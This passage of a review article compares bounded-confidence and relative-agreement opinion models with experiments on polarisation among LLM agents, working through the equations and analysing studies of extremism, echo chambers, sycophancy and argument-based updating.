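Unequal uncertainties change the outcome. Suppose an extremist has an opinion of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1, a moderate has an opinion of 0 and an uncertainty of 1.2, and μ is 1/2. The extremist's range, from 0.8 to 1.0, lies inside the moderate's, from −1.2 to 1.2. The overlap is 0.2, so the relative agreement is 0.2/0.1 − 1 = 1. The moderate's new values are:

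x = 0 + 0.5 × 1 × (0.9 − 0) = 0.45

u = 1.2 + 0.5 × 1 × (0.1 − 1.2) = 0.65

The extremist does not move, because the overlap of 0.2 is smaller than the moderate's uncertainty of 1.2.

After this one meeting, the moderate's range runs from −0.20 to 1.10, so an extremist at −0.9 can no longer influence it, though that extremist could have pulled it just as far before the meeting. A second meeting with the extremist at 0.9 moves the moderate to 0.675 and lowers its uncertainty to 0.375.

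In this model, the population's average distance from the centre can rise because only one of the two agents changes its opinion. But every new opinion still lies between two old ones, so the model doesn't explain where extremism comes from. It explains only how extremism spreads once the researcher has included extremists in the starting population.

### The centre, both ends or one end

Deffuant and colleagues spread opinions evenly from −1 to 1 and let any two agents meet. They gave the agents with the most extreme opinions an uncertainty of 0.1 and all the others a higher uncertainty, U. These values would be half as large on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows four runs with 200 agents and equal numbers of extremists at each end.

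| Moderates' uncertainty (U) | Share of extremists | What the moderates did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 4% became extreme |
| 1.2 | 25% | 43% went to the positive end and 56% to the negative end |
| 1.4 | 10% | 98% went to the negative end |
| 1.4, with another random start | 10% | One agent became extreme |

When moderates are fairly sure of their opinions, extremists attract only the agents close to them. When moderates are less sure, extremists also influence agents in the middle of the scale, and the population can split between the two ends. At an uncertainty of 0.8, extremists had more effect on agents with middling opinions than on those nearest to them, because the many moderates drew those nearby agents towards the centre.

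The move to a single end surprised the researchers, since neither side had more extremists than the other. It begins when the moderates gather near the centre and become surer of their opinions. If their cluster sits slightly to one side, it can lose contact with the extremists at the far end. The extremists at the near end then pull moderates out of the cluster one at a time. The cluster draws these agents back, but each time they drag it a little towards that extreme. If the cluster loses contact with both ends, it stays in the centre, as in the last row of the table.

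Across 84,000 runs, opinions were more likely to converge on one extreme when there were few extremists and the moderates were very uncertain. Having more extremists on one side than the other also made this more likely.

The ordinary bounded-confidence rule can also move a population to one end of the opinion scale if a few confident extremists have a smaller bound than everyone else and so hardly listen to anyone. In simulations where each agent had its own fixed bound, populations often moved to one end when the moderates' bound was about 1 (equivalent to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). They stayed in the centre when that bound was above 1.2. They split between both ends only when it was around 0.4 to 0.5, a narrow range in which the population would form two clusters even without extremists.

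### A dispute about when to stop

In 2012, Meadows and Cliff disputed the original results on populations moving to a single extreme. They each wrote their own version of the model, one in Java and one in Python, and got results that matched each other but not the original. Some populations did move to one extreme, but this was never the usual outcome, and it took many extremists rather than the few needed in the original. They suspected that the original team had made an error.

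The original team then ran the Java program for longer, and most of the disagreement disappeared. The program had measured opinions after 40,000 meetings among 200 agents, while those opinions were still changing. With 3% extremists and an uncertainty of 1.4, nearly every run moved clearly to one side when continued to 150,000 meetings. Many agents settled just short of 0.8, the threshold for extremism, so the team also lowered the threshold to 0.7. With this change and 240,000 meetings, the critics' program closely matched the original results. When there were few extremists and the moderates were very uncertain, the share of runs that moved to one end was often above 80%.

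The original finding therefore holds, although the 2002 paper had not specified these details and the lower threshold makes extremism somewhat easier to reach. The critics did find a weakness in how the original team classified outcomes. The team used the index

y = p₊² + p₋²

where p₊ and p₋ are the shares of moderates who end up at each extreme. The index is 0 if all of them stay moderate, 0.5 if they split evenly between the ends, and 1 if they all go to the same end. But if 70% go to one end and the rest stay moderate, y is 0.49, almost the same as for an even split. The population's average opinion has to be checked as well.

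The dispute matters for LLM experiments mainly because it shows how slowly opinions become extreme. After 40,000 meetings, about 400 for each of the 200 agents, the population had still not become extreme. These runs used a fairly low μ of 0.2, so opinions may change faster at other settings. But most LLM experiments last between 10 and 100 rounds, so a population of LLM agents that followed this model might look moderate throughout.

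### Sparse networks favour both ends

The number of neighbours each agent has also affects which extreme the population moves to, and whether it moves to one or splits between both. In *The role of network topology on extremism propagation*, Amblard and Deffuant ran the relative agreement model on a grid where each agent had eight neighbours. With equal numbers of extremists on both sides, the population never moved to a single extreme.

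They then used small-world networks of 1,000 agents, in which 5% were extremists and the moderates had an uncertainty of 1.8. If all agents could meet, such a population would move to one end. With few neighbours per agent, it split between both ends, because each extremist quickly won over the agents around it, forming patches that grew until they met a patch of the opposite opinion. With more neighbours, the moderates had time to gather in the centre first. At intermediate numbers of neighbours, the population sometimes stayed there, and above a critical number it moved to one end. More random ties lowered the critical number.

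The number of neighbours therefore has a different effect here than in the Deffuant model, where it hardly changes the confidence bound at which two large camps form. A researcher who seeds an LLM network with confident extremists should expect local patches of opposite extremes if the network is sparse, and might see a slow move to one end if it is fully connected.

### Agents that push each other apart

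Opinions can become extreme without any initial extremists if agents who strongly disagree move further apart. *Deffuant opinion dynamics with attraction and repulsion* (Lanchier and Mercer, 2023) adds this repulsion to the Deffuant rule. Neighbours whose opinions differ by at most a threshold θ compromise as usual. If they differ by more, each moves away from the other by a share r of the gap, which multiplies the gap by 1 + 2r.

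Suppose θ is 1, r is 0.1, and two neighbours start at −0.6 and 0.6. After one meeting they are at −0.72 and 0.72, and after two they are at about −0.86 and 0.86. After three they are at about −1.04 and 1.04, outside the original scale of −1 to 1.

Lanchier and Mercer studied an infinite line of agents, each with two neighbours, whose starting opinions are evenly spread. Without repulsion, the line reaches consensus if the confidence bound θ is above 1, which corresponds to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With any repulsion, however weak, it never reaches consensus unless θ is at least as large as the widest possible gap between starting opinions. Instead, the opinions of at least one pair of neighbours move apart without limit, and Lanchier and Mercer suspect that this happens to all pairs.

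Their proof tracks a large gap between the opinions of two neighbours. When these two meet, the gap is multiplied by 1 + 2r. Their meetings with the agents on either side are twice as frequent and can close the gap, but they always leave one nearby that is at least (1 + 2r)/(1 + 3r) times as large. When r is 0.1, the two factors are 1.2 and 0.923. One meeting of the first kind and two of the second multiply the gap by at least 1.2 × 0.923², or about 1.02, so large gaps tend to grow.

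The theorem does not carry over directly to LLM experiments. In a finite group, all agents might start within θ of each other and agree. LLM agents also usually answer on a scale with fixed ends, so repulsion would crowd them at both ends rather than drive them apart forever. In a related model, Meadows and Cliff's relative disagreement model, extreme opinions spread through purely local interactions.

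### A thousand agents who leave the middle

In the largest LLM experiment on this question, neutral agents almost disappeared. Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, ran 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents that discussed gun control, abortion bans or support for the two main US parties. The agents had no personalities or backgrounds. They had four friends on average, and each started with one of five opinions, from strongly left to strongly right. In every round, each agent chose to keep its current partner or switch to a random new one, wrote a message to persuade that partner, and updated its opinion after reading the messages it had received.

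At the start, 40% of the agents were neutral. By the end, 22.5% were neutral on party support, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control.

The last two results are impossible under the Deffuant rule. Piao and colleagues score opinions from −2 to 2, so the average distance from neutral is at least 1 if nobody is neutral. The starting opinions followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution. If moderate opinions were at least as common as strong ones, the average distance started at no more than 0.9. By the end of the discussions, it was at least 0.996 on gun control and at least 0.949 on abortion. The number of neutral agents fell less on party support, and that drop doesn't show whether the Deffuant rule could have produced it.

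These figures count an agent that moves from neutral to moderately left, so they do not show how many agents reached the ends of the scale. They also do not show that interaction caused the change.

Part of the shift to extreme opinions came from the language model's own political leaning. Piao and colleagues paired agents who held the same opinion and let one try to persuade the other of it. Right-leaning agents sometimes switched to the left after a single exchange, but left-leaning agents did not switch to the right. Neither confident extremists nor repulsion can explain this, because both agents already agreed. In the full simulations, the left-leaning camp was larger. With Llama 3 the imbalance was towards the right, so its direction depends on the language model.

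The prompt may also have pushed agents away from neutrality. In the discussion of party support, the neutral option was to "not have a tendency", but the update prompt included the question "Have you been persuaded to decide your tendency". A neutral agent could easily read this as a request to pick a side.

### Did the two camps come from interaction?

Piao and colleagues added a self-check to remove the model's leaning. Agents had to confirm that their messages matched their opinions and that any change of opinion was "plausible and valid". If they answered no, they tried again, and after too many failures they did nothing in that stage. With this check the camps became roughly equal, and Piao and colleagues concluded that polarisation comes from interaction rather than the model's bias.

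Besides removing bias, the check makes agents more stubborn, because an agent must justify every change of opinion and keeps its current opinion if it cannot. On average, more than 60% of opinion updates failed the check at least once. This stubbornness could preserve two camps that would otherwise have merged or drifted to one side.

Experiments that change who talks to whom give better evidence that interaction matters. When agents kept their original neighbours or always met random partners, one camp ended up with about 75% of the population. Two balanced camps formed only when agents could choose whether to continue with a partner. The share of exchanges within a camp then rose to between 48.5% and 88.3%, depending on the topic. This agrees with the prediction that rewiring makes two large camps more likely.

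The experiment gives little support to repulsion. Only 0.8% to 2.1% of agents became more extreme in response to opponents. When Piao and colleagues showed agents in an already polarised population only messages from moderate opponents, opinions became about 2% less polarised, whereas strong repulsion would have made them more polarised.

Immovable extremists had a clearer effect. The researchers added influencers who sent the same message to all other agents. When these influencers held strong opinions, split equally between left and right, the population became significantly more polarised. Neutral influencers lowered polarisation by 28%. The researchers supplied the extreme opinions themselves, as modellers do in the relative agreement model.

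Dhayalkar's stubborn agents, by contrast, prevented agreement but did not persuade the others. The results may differ because Piao and colleagues' influencers reached everyone and gave reasons, while Dhayalkar's agents mostly received one random neighbour's estimate per round, without reasons.

### Extreme opinions with and without an echo chamber

An earlier experiment helps separate the effect of who agents read from the effect of the language model. In *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (Ohagi, 2024), 100 agents discussed whether AI should have human rights. They ran on the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Twenty agents started with each of five stances, from "absolutely must give" (−2) to "absolutely must not give" (2). In each of ten turns, every agent read the stances and reasons of five others and stated its own again.

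A rule decided whom each agent read. For an agent i on the positive side, the chance of reading agent j depended on

1 / (1 + e^(−α(sⱼ − sᵢ)))

where s is an agent's stance and α sets the strength of the echo chamber. The chance keeps rising as the other agent's stance becomes more extreme. With α at 1, an agent at 1 was about 15 times as likely to read a given agent at 2 as one at −2, and about 1.5 times as likely to read it as one with exactly its own stance. With α at 0.5, the first figure falls to 3.4. This differs from a confidence bound, which treats an equally distant moderate and extremist alike. The rule itself pushes towards extremism, because agents mostly hear allies who are at least as extreme as they are.

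| Model, in English | Weak echo chamber (α = 0.5) | Strong echo chamber (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | All at "better not to give" | 69 at "better not to give", 31 at "better to give" |
| GPT-4 | 99 at "absolutely must not give" | 55 at "absolutely must not give", 45 at "absolutely must give" |

The strong echo chamber produced two camps with both models, but the camps were extreme only with GPT-4. GPT-4 agents also became extreme in the weak echo chamber, where almost all of them moved to the same end. Setting α to 0.1 or −0.1, which makes the choice of partners nearly random, gave much the same results. So the exposure rule mattered for the split into two camps but had little effect on the move to one end.

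Even the strong echo chamber did not always lead to extremism. Ohagi also asked whether students with a master's degree should do a doctorate or get a job. Under the same rule, GPT-4 agents split in English, with 43 at each end, but all 100 became neutral in Japanese. How the model treats the question in each language must therefore matter too.

The agents seem to have amplified whichever side was larger, perhaps helped by the rule that showed them more extreme allies. When 60% of GPT-4 agents started at "better to give" in a weak echo chamber, the whole population moved to "absolutely must give", the opposite end from before. The average opinion moved from only −0.5 to −2. A constant drift towards refusing rights would have moved the agents the other way, so it does not explain the results either.

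Ohagi also gave every agent the same personality. When all of them were "stubborn", hardly anyone changed stance in ten turns. When all were "easily swayed", the final stances were much the same as without a personality. In a statistical fit, stubborn agents' own previous stance had a weight of 0.999 and their partners' average stance had a weight of 0.009. For easily swayed agents, the weights were 0.203 and 0.895. So prompts can set something like the uncertainty in the relative agreement model. But that model's main prediction is about populations with stubborn agents at the extremes and easily swayed ones in between, and populations with a single personality do not test it.

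### Does personality make a population extreme?

Agents may be more likely to end up agreeing if they all have the same personality. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) mainly varied the mixture of personalities, in 991 simulations of 100 agents covering six contested topics and six language models. Prompts gave each agent a level of each Big Five personality trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The agents posted on a simulated social network, where they could follow and unfollow each other, and privately stated their opinions on a scale from −3 to 3.

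Agents in populations with varied personalities held more widely spread opinions, but were less segregated into like-minded camps. Populations with similar personalities tended to form echo chambers in which most agents agreed. A study that measures only the spread of opinions or only segregation can therefore give a misleading picture of polarisation.

More openness increased polarisation among disagreeable agents but reduced it among agreeable ones. This pattern appeared in more than one model family, although the estimate for the main model depended heavily on a few data points.

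Much of this could come from the prompts. Agents with different personalities may prefer different opinions before they read anything, and a wider mix of personalities would then produce a wider spread of opinions without any social influence. The feed is another built-in cause, because it favoured posts by agents with similar opinions. One term in its ranking formula was

1 − |xᵢ − xⱼ| / 6

which is 1 for two agents who fully agree and 0 for two at opposite ends. The other terms rewarded popular and recent posts, and posts by accounts that the agent followed. Distant opinions were therefore less visible, but never completely hidden as they would be under a strict bound. The differences between populations are still informative, since all of them used the same kind of feed. They show that personality prompts matter, but cannot be used to work out whether agents who disagree push each other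 towards the extremes.

### Which explanation fits best?

The evidence is strongest for whole populations moving towards one side. In some of Fadel and colleagues' runs, agents who began evenly divided all ended at the same extreme. Ohagi's GPT-4 populations did much the same when there was no strong echo chamber. Neither experiment included a small group of immovable extremists, and repulsion would have sent agents to both ends.

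Drift towards a fixed position explains only some of these cases. It fits the right-leaning agents who switched sides after talking to somebody who agreed with them, but not the GPT-4 population that moved to the opposite end when its starting majority changed. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction within a group can amplify a model's biases, create new ones or overturn individual preferences, and that the effect changes with the size of the group. The position one agent drifts to on its own may therefore be a poor predictor of where a large group will end up.

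Repulsion has the weakest support. Dhayalkar's agents sometimes moved away from their peers, but drift could explain some or all of this. In the simulations by Sarangi and colleagues, contact with opponents brought opinions closer together, which is hard to explain if disagreement drives agents apart.

The relative agreement model remains largely untested on LLM agents. Researchers could place stubborn agents at both ends of the scale, make the rest easily swayed, and vary how many neighbours each agent has. The model predicts that opinions will gather at both extremes on a sparse network, but often at only one if every agent can interact with every other and the discussion lasts long enough. To prevent drift from determining the result, researchers would need a question on which isolated agents keep their initial opinions, and a comparison group without the stubborn agents.

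## What changes when opinions are arguments and not numbers?

Agents in a bounded-confidence model share only their opinions. LLM agents also give reasons, and a reason can persuade an agent that would have ignored the opinion alone. This undermines all the model's main assumptions, but some modified versions keep a confidence bound.

### Where arguments break the assumptions

Suppose a town is debating a new tram line, and an agent at 0.2 opposes it because of the cost. A supporter at 0.9 who says trams are pleasant may have no effect, while another at 0.9 who shows that the national government will pay may change the agent's mind. The gap is 0.7 both times, so a confidence bound can't explain the difference.

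An argument can also move an agent away from the opinion of the agent who made it. A supporter at 0.6 might give a supporter at 0.8 a reason it had not heard before, and the listener might then move to 0.9. The Deffuant rule would move it down towards 0.6. Two agents on the same side for different reasons can therefore make each other more extreme without any repulsion.

A single number also hides an agent's reasons. In *Natural-Language Multi-Agent Simulations of Argumentative Opinion Dynamics* (2022), agents built on the early language model GPT-2 debated the legalisation of drugs, and each remembered a limited number of short posts. The program calculated an agent's opinion from those posts:

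opinion = S(con) / (S(pro) + S(con))

S(pro) and S(con) measure how poorly GPT-2 predicts statements for and against legalisation after processing the posts. If S(con) is 1.5 times S(pro), the opinion is 0.6. Two agents can both have an opinion of 0.6 with no posts in common.

When these agents only passed on existing posts, they polarised if they favoured posts that confirmed their opinion or came from like-minded agents, as simpler models predict. Once agents also wrote their own posts, the outcome depended mostly on their properties as authors. The experiments compared authors of predictable and surprising text, and the Deffuant model has no parameter for this difference. Wording also changed the outcome in Dhayalkar's simulations.

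Memory causes another problem. If μ is 0.1 and a neighbour states the same opinion ten times, a listener that follows the Deffuant rule closes 65% of the gap. An LLM agent that remembers the first message may ignore the other nine, or may take the repetition as a sign of confidence. In the experiments by Chuang and colleagues, agents that kept a running summary of their conversations ended further apart than agents with a full record.

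Finally, an agent's text may not match its assigned opinion. Brockers and colleagues found that models sometimes failed to hold their assigned opinion even before the discussion started, for example on a question about music. This can hide a confidence bound. Suppose the bound ε is 0.3 and an agent at 0.7 reads a post by an agent assigned 0.1, but the post sounds more like 0.5. The reader responds because the post seems only 0.2 away, but a researcher using the assigned opinions would conclude that influence had crossed a gap of 0.6.

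### The ship of Theseus debate

The Deffuant model also assumes that agents move up the opinion scale as easily as down. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with the ship of Theseus puzzle, which they chose because it has no scientifically correct answer for the models to return to. Cau, Failla and Rossetti later used the same puzzle on segregated networks.

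Each population had 140 agents, all running on Mistral 7B or all on Llama 3 8B, and any two could meet. Opinions ranged from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In each of 30 rounds, the program drew 140 random pairs and made one agent in each pair the "discussant" and the other the "opponent". The discussant asked the opponent what it thought of a statement, and the opponent gave its opinion and an argument. The discussant replied in a fixed format. It restated its original opinion, continued with "After reading your argument my conclusions are", and said whether it accepted, rejected or ignored the opponent's stance, and why. As in the later study, the discussant's opinion then moved one point towards the opponent's, one point away or not at all. The opponent's opinion didn't change.

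The statement told the story of the ship and ended with the claim that it is "still the same ship on which he originally sailed" (the positive form) or "completely different from the one he originally sailed" (the negative form). The researchers tried three starting distributions: 20 agents at each of the seven opinions, about half the agents at each end of the scale, and 101 agents at "strongly disagree" with the rest at "disagree" or "mildly disagree".

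From the first two starting points, agents on both LLMs ended up agreeing with the statement, whichever ending it had. A bounded-confidence model predicts neither result. In that model, evenly spread opinions should form one cluster near neutral or several clusters on both sides of it, and two groups at opposite ends should never move if ε is below 1.

With the third starting point, none of the Mistral agents agreed with the statement at first, but they still came to agree with it. No rule that averages opinions can produce this shift. The Llama agents continued to disagree with the statement.

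### Sycophancy or selective agreement?

Cau and colleagues first attributed the convergence to agreeableness and sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to, but rejected this explanation in their revised manuscript. In August 2025 a journal published what appears to be the same study under the title *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025). The paper concludes that the agents show "neither bounded confidence nor indiscriminate agreement".

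The main evidence is in the revised manuscript, where Cau and colleagues report that Mistral agents accepted more than 60% of arguments from opponents who agreed with the statement more than the agents did, but as few as 20% from opponents who agreed with it less. The agents also rejected arguments more often when the opponent agreed less. A purely sycophantic agent would have accepted both kinds of argument equally often.

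The table shows how often Mistral agents changed their opinion in a discussion of the positive statement, when opinions started evenly spread. It covers every opinion except the lowest.

| Discussant's opinion | Moved down | Stayed | Moved up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree | 14% | 24% | 62% |
| Mildly disagree | 12% | 25% | 63% |
| Neutral | 7% | 22% | 71% |
| Mildly agree | 6% | 43% | 51% |
| Agree | 26% | 64% | 10% |
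| Strongly agree | 68% | 32% | – |

The moves lead towards "agree" from both sides, much as they would if agents drifted to a fixed position.

Mistral agents were more likely to accept a more favourable opinion the further it was from their own, which is the opposite of what a confidence bound predicts. Llama agents treated the two directions more equally, and nearby opinions persuaded them more. The manuscript's conclusion calls this "a form of bounded confidence", but influence that fades with distance is a weaker claim than a confidence bound. The experiment also can't show how strongly agents respond at each distance, because the program moved them by one point whenever they accepted an argument. That closed the whole gap between two neighbouring opinions but only a sixth of the gap between the two ends of the scale.

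It is also unclear whether agents responded to the arguments or to the opinion labels. Opponents had to begin by stating their opinion in words such as "strongly agree", and a model might favour replies because they contain the word "agree". Researchers could test this by removing the label and showing the discussant only the argument.

Llama's results changed between the two versions of the study. In the revised manuscript, Llama populations that started with evenly spread opinions mostly ended up mildly disagreeing that the ship was completely different. They still agreed that it was the same ship, so their two answers were consistent. Mistral agents agreed with both statements, which looks more like a tendency to agree than an opinion about the ship.

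One of the arguments against sycophancy in the LLM agents is doubtful. In simulations by Cau and colleagues, most simple agents that always accept ended at "strongly disagree", and most that always reject ended at "strongly agree". The LLM agents did not behave like the agents that always accept, which the researchers count as further evidence against sycophancy. But if a rule treats both directions alike and opinions start evenly spread, agents that always accept should gather near the centre, and agents that always reject should split between the two ends.

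The reported results are what we would expect if the program treated an opponent's opinion as lower when it was actually equal to the agent's own. Accepting would then lower an agent's opinion and rejecting would raise it, even though the two already agreed. If the later network study used the same code, this error would also explain why its Llama agents changed their opinions when they met only agents who shared them. The code is public, so researchers could check. The error would not affect acceptance rates between agents with different opinions, which are the better evidence against sycophancy.

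### Repairs that keep a confidence bound

The simplest way to model the asymmetry is to give agents two bounds, a larger one for opinions above their own and a smaller one for opinions below. Hegselmann and Krause considered such bounds, which can move a whole population to one side. But new opinions would still lie within the range of the old ones, so two bounds could not reproduce the behaviour of the Mistral agents who all started out disagreeing with a statement and ended up agreeing with it.

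We can represent several linked opinions by giving each agent a list of numbers and applying ε to the distance between two lists. Agents then have fewer compatible partners. If opinions are evenly spread and ε is 0.3, an agent in the middle can interact with 60% of the others when there is one topic, 28% when there are two (πε²) and 11% when there are three (4πε³/3). Two agents who almost agree about trams may ignore each other because they disagree about taxes.

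*Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (Kataoka, Euzenat and Hasebe, 2026) separates opinions from the beliefs that support them. An opinion, such as support for a tram line, is a number from 0 to 1. Beliefs are logical statements about three facts: whether the city builds the tram, whether traffic jams are low and whether taxes are low. These facts can combine in eight ways, and an agent's beliefs rule some of the combinations out. The distance between two agents' beliefs is the number of combinations that only one of them considers possible.

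Agents influence each other only if their opinions differ by at most ε and their beliefs by at most a second bound, δ. In an example where ε is 0.4 and δ is 3, Alice fully supports the tram (1.0) and believes that it would reduce traffic jams. Bob's opinion is 0.6, and he believes that the tram would raise taxes. Their beliefs differ on two combinations, so both gaps are within the bounds. If Alice averages her opinion with Bob's, she moves to 0.8. Celia's beliefs are logically equivalent to Bob's, but Alice ignores her because her opinion, 0.4, is too far from Alice's.

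Beliefs can also change an opinion directly. If Alice adopts Bob's belief and keeps her own, she expects a tram to bring less traffic and higher taxes. All agents share a ranking of the eight combinations, and this one scores 6/7. To keep her opinion coherent with her beliefs, Alice moves her opinion halfway from 1.0 to 6/7, which gives 0.93. After exchanging opinions, agents can also adjust their beliefs to fit the new opinion.

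Kataoka and colleagues ran this model with 100 agents who could replace neighbours outside either bound. They counted a group as an echo chamber if at least half of its members' ties stayed within the group, all members held the same opinion (or the same beliefs), and their differences had never grown. The table gives averages over many values of ε and δ.

| What agents exchange | Opinion echo chambers | Agents in them | Belief echo chambers | Agents in them |
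|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions only | 1.71 | 97% | – | – |
| Beliefs only | – | – | 1.91 | 71% |
| Both | 2.59 | 86% | 2.41 | 67% |
| Both, kept coherent | 1.97 | 19% | 2.85 | 70% |

When agents exchanged both, they formed more echo chambers of each kind, probably because they had to pass two tests before they could influence each other. Coherence then increased the number of belief echo chambers but reduced the number of opinion echo chambers. The original paper had reported an increase in both, but the researchers found a mistake in their analysis code and published a correction in November 2026.

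The fall from 86% to 19% may partly reflect the strict definition. Members' opinions could differ by no more than 0.00001, and a group no longer counted if its opinions had ever moved apart. An agent that keeps adjusting its opinion to its beliefs could easily break this condition while the group still nearly agrees.

The model doesn't involve LLMs, but it suggests an experiment. Researchers could give LLM agents the same opinion but different reasons for holding it, and check whether these agents influence each other less than agents who share their reasons. If so, a single bound on opinions would predict too few clusters.

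### Influence that depends on the quality of an argument

There are two simple ways to add argument quality to the Deffuant rule. One is to multiply μ by a quality score q between 0 and 1, so that better arguments close more of the gap between two opinions but still have no effect when the gap exceeds ε. The other is to widen ε for better arguments, for example by setting it to 0.2 + 0.8q.

The second version changes the predictions much more. An argument with a q of 1 can reach anyone, so if every agent occasionally produces one, any fixed, connected network reaches consensus, as it does under Kozma and Barrat's soft rule. The number of clusters at a given moment would depend on how often agents find very good arguments.

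Either version needs a measure of quality that does not depend on how far the reader's opinion moved. Without one, either version could explain any result. Cau and colleagues took a step towards this with a small classifier for logical fallacies, which labelled 16% to 27% of opponents' distinct statements as fallacious, depending on the setting. The most common types included irrelevant premises and appeals to authority. After such statements, Llama agents changed their opinion in 65% to 79% of cases and Mistral agents in 54% to 61%.

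Cau and Pansanella conclude that fallacies significantly influence the agents, but these figures don't show that. They include moves away from the opponent's opinion as well as towards it, and the manuscript gives no figure for sound arguments. The Mistral agents in the table above changed their opinion in 36% to 78% of all discussions, depending on the opinion they held, so a rate of 54% after a fallacy may not be unusual.

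The arguments may also have been too repetitive for a good test of quality. In the first version of the study, in runs that began polarised, fewer than a quarter of the Mistral opponents' statements were distinct, even though they were instructed in the prompt to avoid arguments already used.

### When an equation updates the belief

Instead of making the equations more like language, some researchers let an equation update each agent's opinion and use the language model mainly to put it into words. Reji (2026), in *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion*, uses this approach to simulate attitudes to immigration after a protest march in Dublin in April 2025. The simulation has 100 agents on a small-world network and covers 15 days. Each day, every agent reads news and writes a short post with Mistral 7B, which then scores the post from −1 (in favour of immigration) to 1 (against).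 An equation sets the agent's new attitude a:

a(t) = k a(t−1) + (1 − k) (0.4 s + 0.3 p + 0.3 c)

Here k is the agent's inertia, between 0.5 and 1, and s is the score of its own post. The term c combines four beliefs, about economic threat, cultural threat, security threat and humanitarian duty. The peer pull p is the gap between the agent's attitude and its neighbours' average score, multiplied by the agent's conformity and by its trust in others.

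Reji cites bounded-confidence models as the basis for the equations, but the peer pull has no cut-off and grows with the gap. The equation also draws strong attitudes towards the centre without any disagreement. Suppose an agent is at 0.9, its own post and its neighbours' posts all score 0.9, c is 0.6 and k is 0.75. The next day its attitude is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × (0.4 × 0.9 + 0 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.81

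If c stays the same and posts keep matching attitudes, the whole group falls to about 0.35 after 15 days. Two opposing camps could therefore move closer together without reading each other's posts.

In this system, the language model affects an agent's attitude as well as expressing it, because the score of the agent's own post feeds back into the equation with a weight of 0.4. If Mistral writes posts that are milder than the agent's attitude, the attitude becomes milder too.

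The *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* keeps the two parts further apart. The program stores each agent's belief b as a probability. One call to a language model turns it into a comment, and a second call reads the comment and returns a number e for how strongly it supports one side. Each listener then updates its belief:

b′ = b + η (e − b) + ρ (b₀ − b)

b₀ is the agent's first belief, and η and ρ depend on how stubborn the researchers make it. This is close to the Friedkin–Johnsen rule and has no confidence bound. Its developers tested it with 20 agents on each of four models, using an invented dispute over rail and roads in a fictional town. When some agents were stubborn, disagreement lasted, and final beliefs closely matched the equation's predictions.

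A stubbornness setting of 16 gives an agent's first belief a permanent weight of 83%. If such an agent starts at 0.9 and hears opinions that average 0.5, it settles at about 0.83. One that starts at 0.1 and hears the same average settles at about 0.17. A researcher who saw only these two final groups might conclude that the confidence bound was below 0.66, the gap between them, even though the agents never stop influencing each other.

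*Belief Engine* describes a related system that stores the arguments an agent has heard and uses them to update its stance. The updates are made in log-odds, ln(b / (1 − b)), where b is the agent's belief, and settings control how readily the agent takes up evidence and how firmly it holds to its prior view. Under a plain log-odds rule, an argument that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a belief of 0.2 to 0.40 and a belief of 0.8 to 0.92. The size of the change depends on the evidence and the listener's current belief, not on the gap between the speaker's and listener's opinions.

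These systems give researchers control over their agents and a record of why each belief changed. But the clusters they produce are poor evidence about whether language models obey bounded confidence, because the programmer chose the update rule. If the belief layer uses a Deffuant rule with ε = 0.2, we would expect clusters from any language model that can turn a number into words and back. If the rule has no cut-off, a lack of bounded-confidence clusters would be equally weak evidence.

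Such a system can show how language distorts opinions as they pass between agents. When no agent was stubborn, opinions should have converged at 0.50. They did with GPT-5.4, but they ended at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout, because small misreadings in the same direction added up. With Claude, for example, a belief of 0.35 reached listeners as 0.24. If the equation had a confidence bound of 0.2, a listener at 0.5 would respond to 0.35 but ignore 0.24, so misreadings could create clusters that the equation alone would not. Those clusters would reflect how the model writes and reads opinions, not which opinions would change its own. To find that out, researchers have to have the model generate each new opinion, as Piao and colleagues did, and then infer the update rule from the results.

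## Could the experiments detect a confidence bound if there were one?

Most of the experiments could not have detected a confidence bound. Detecting one requires opinion scores fine enough to show where influence stops, and many exchanges between agents who disagree strongly. Few experiments with LLM agents have had both. Some could not have found a bound in the LLM itself, because the researchers' own program decided who could influence whom, as in the simulation by Ju and colleagues, or calculated each new opinion, as in Reji's.

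### Four ways to score an opinion

| Method | What it measures | Which models allow it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent states a rating | The label or number the agent gives when asked | Any model that follows instructions |
| A second model judges the text | How a reader would classify what the agent wrote | Any model |
| Text embeddings | Whether the text is more similar to a statement for or against the claim | Any model |
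| Token probabilities | How likely the model is to give each possible answer | Models that reveal these probabilities, mostly open ones |

A stated rating is the simplest measure of an agent's opinion, but other agents usually respond to what the agent writes, which may not match its rating. A tendency to agree with any statement can also distort the rating.

Fadel and colleagues used both of the first two methods. Each agent gave a label from "strongly against" to "strongly for" and a few sentences of reasoning, which a second model scored. Groups usually ended with less varied opinions than isolated agents under both methods. But the difference between fully connected and small-world networks was no longer statistically significant when measured with the agents' own labels.

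A second model, the judge, labels the same text that the agent's neighbours read, but it makes its own mistakes. To check it, one of the researchers labelled 1,473 texts by hand. Agreement between the two, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.78 overall but only 0.65 for texts written by Qwen. About 31% of the judge's labels differed from the researcher's by exactly one step, which is 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

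The judge's instructions also affect the scores. Ju and colleagues normally asked the judge which side a text supported and then how strongly. When they asked for a single score instead, the share of Llama 2's updates on the wrong side rose from 11.8% to 49.3% on a fully connected network. Removing line breaks and apostrophes from the prompts reduced Llama 3's average error from 2.1 to 1.2 points on a scale from −5 to 5. Scores were least reliable near neutral.

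The third method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts. Probine and colleagues compared each post with two reference texts:

score = sim(post, text in favour) − sim(post, text against)

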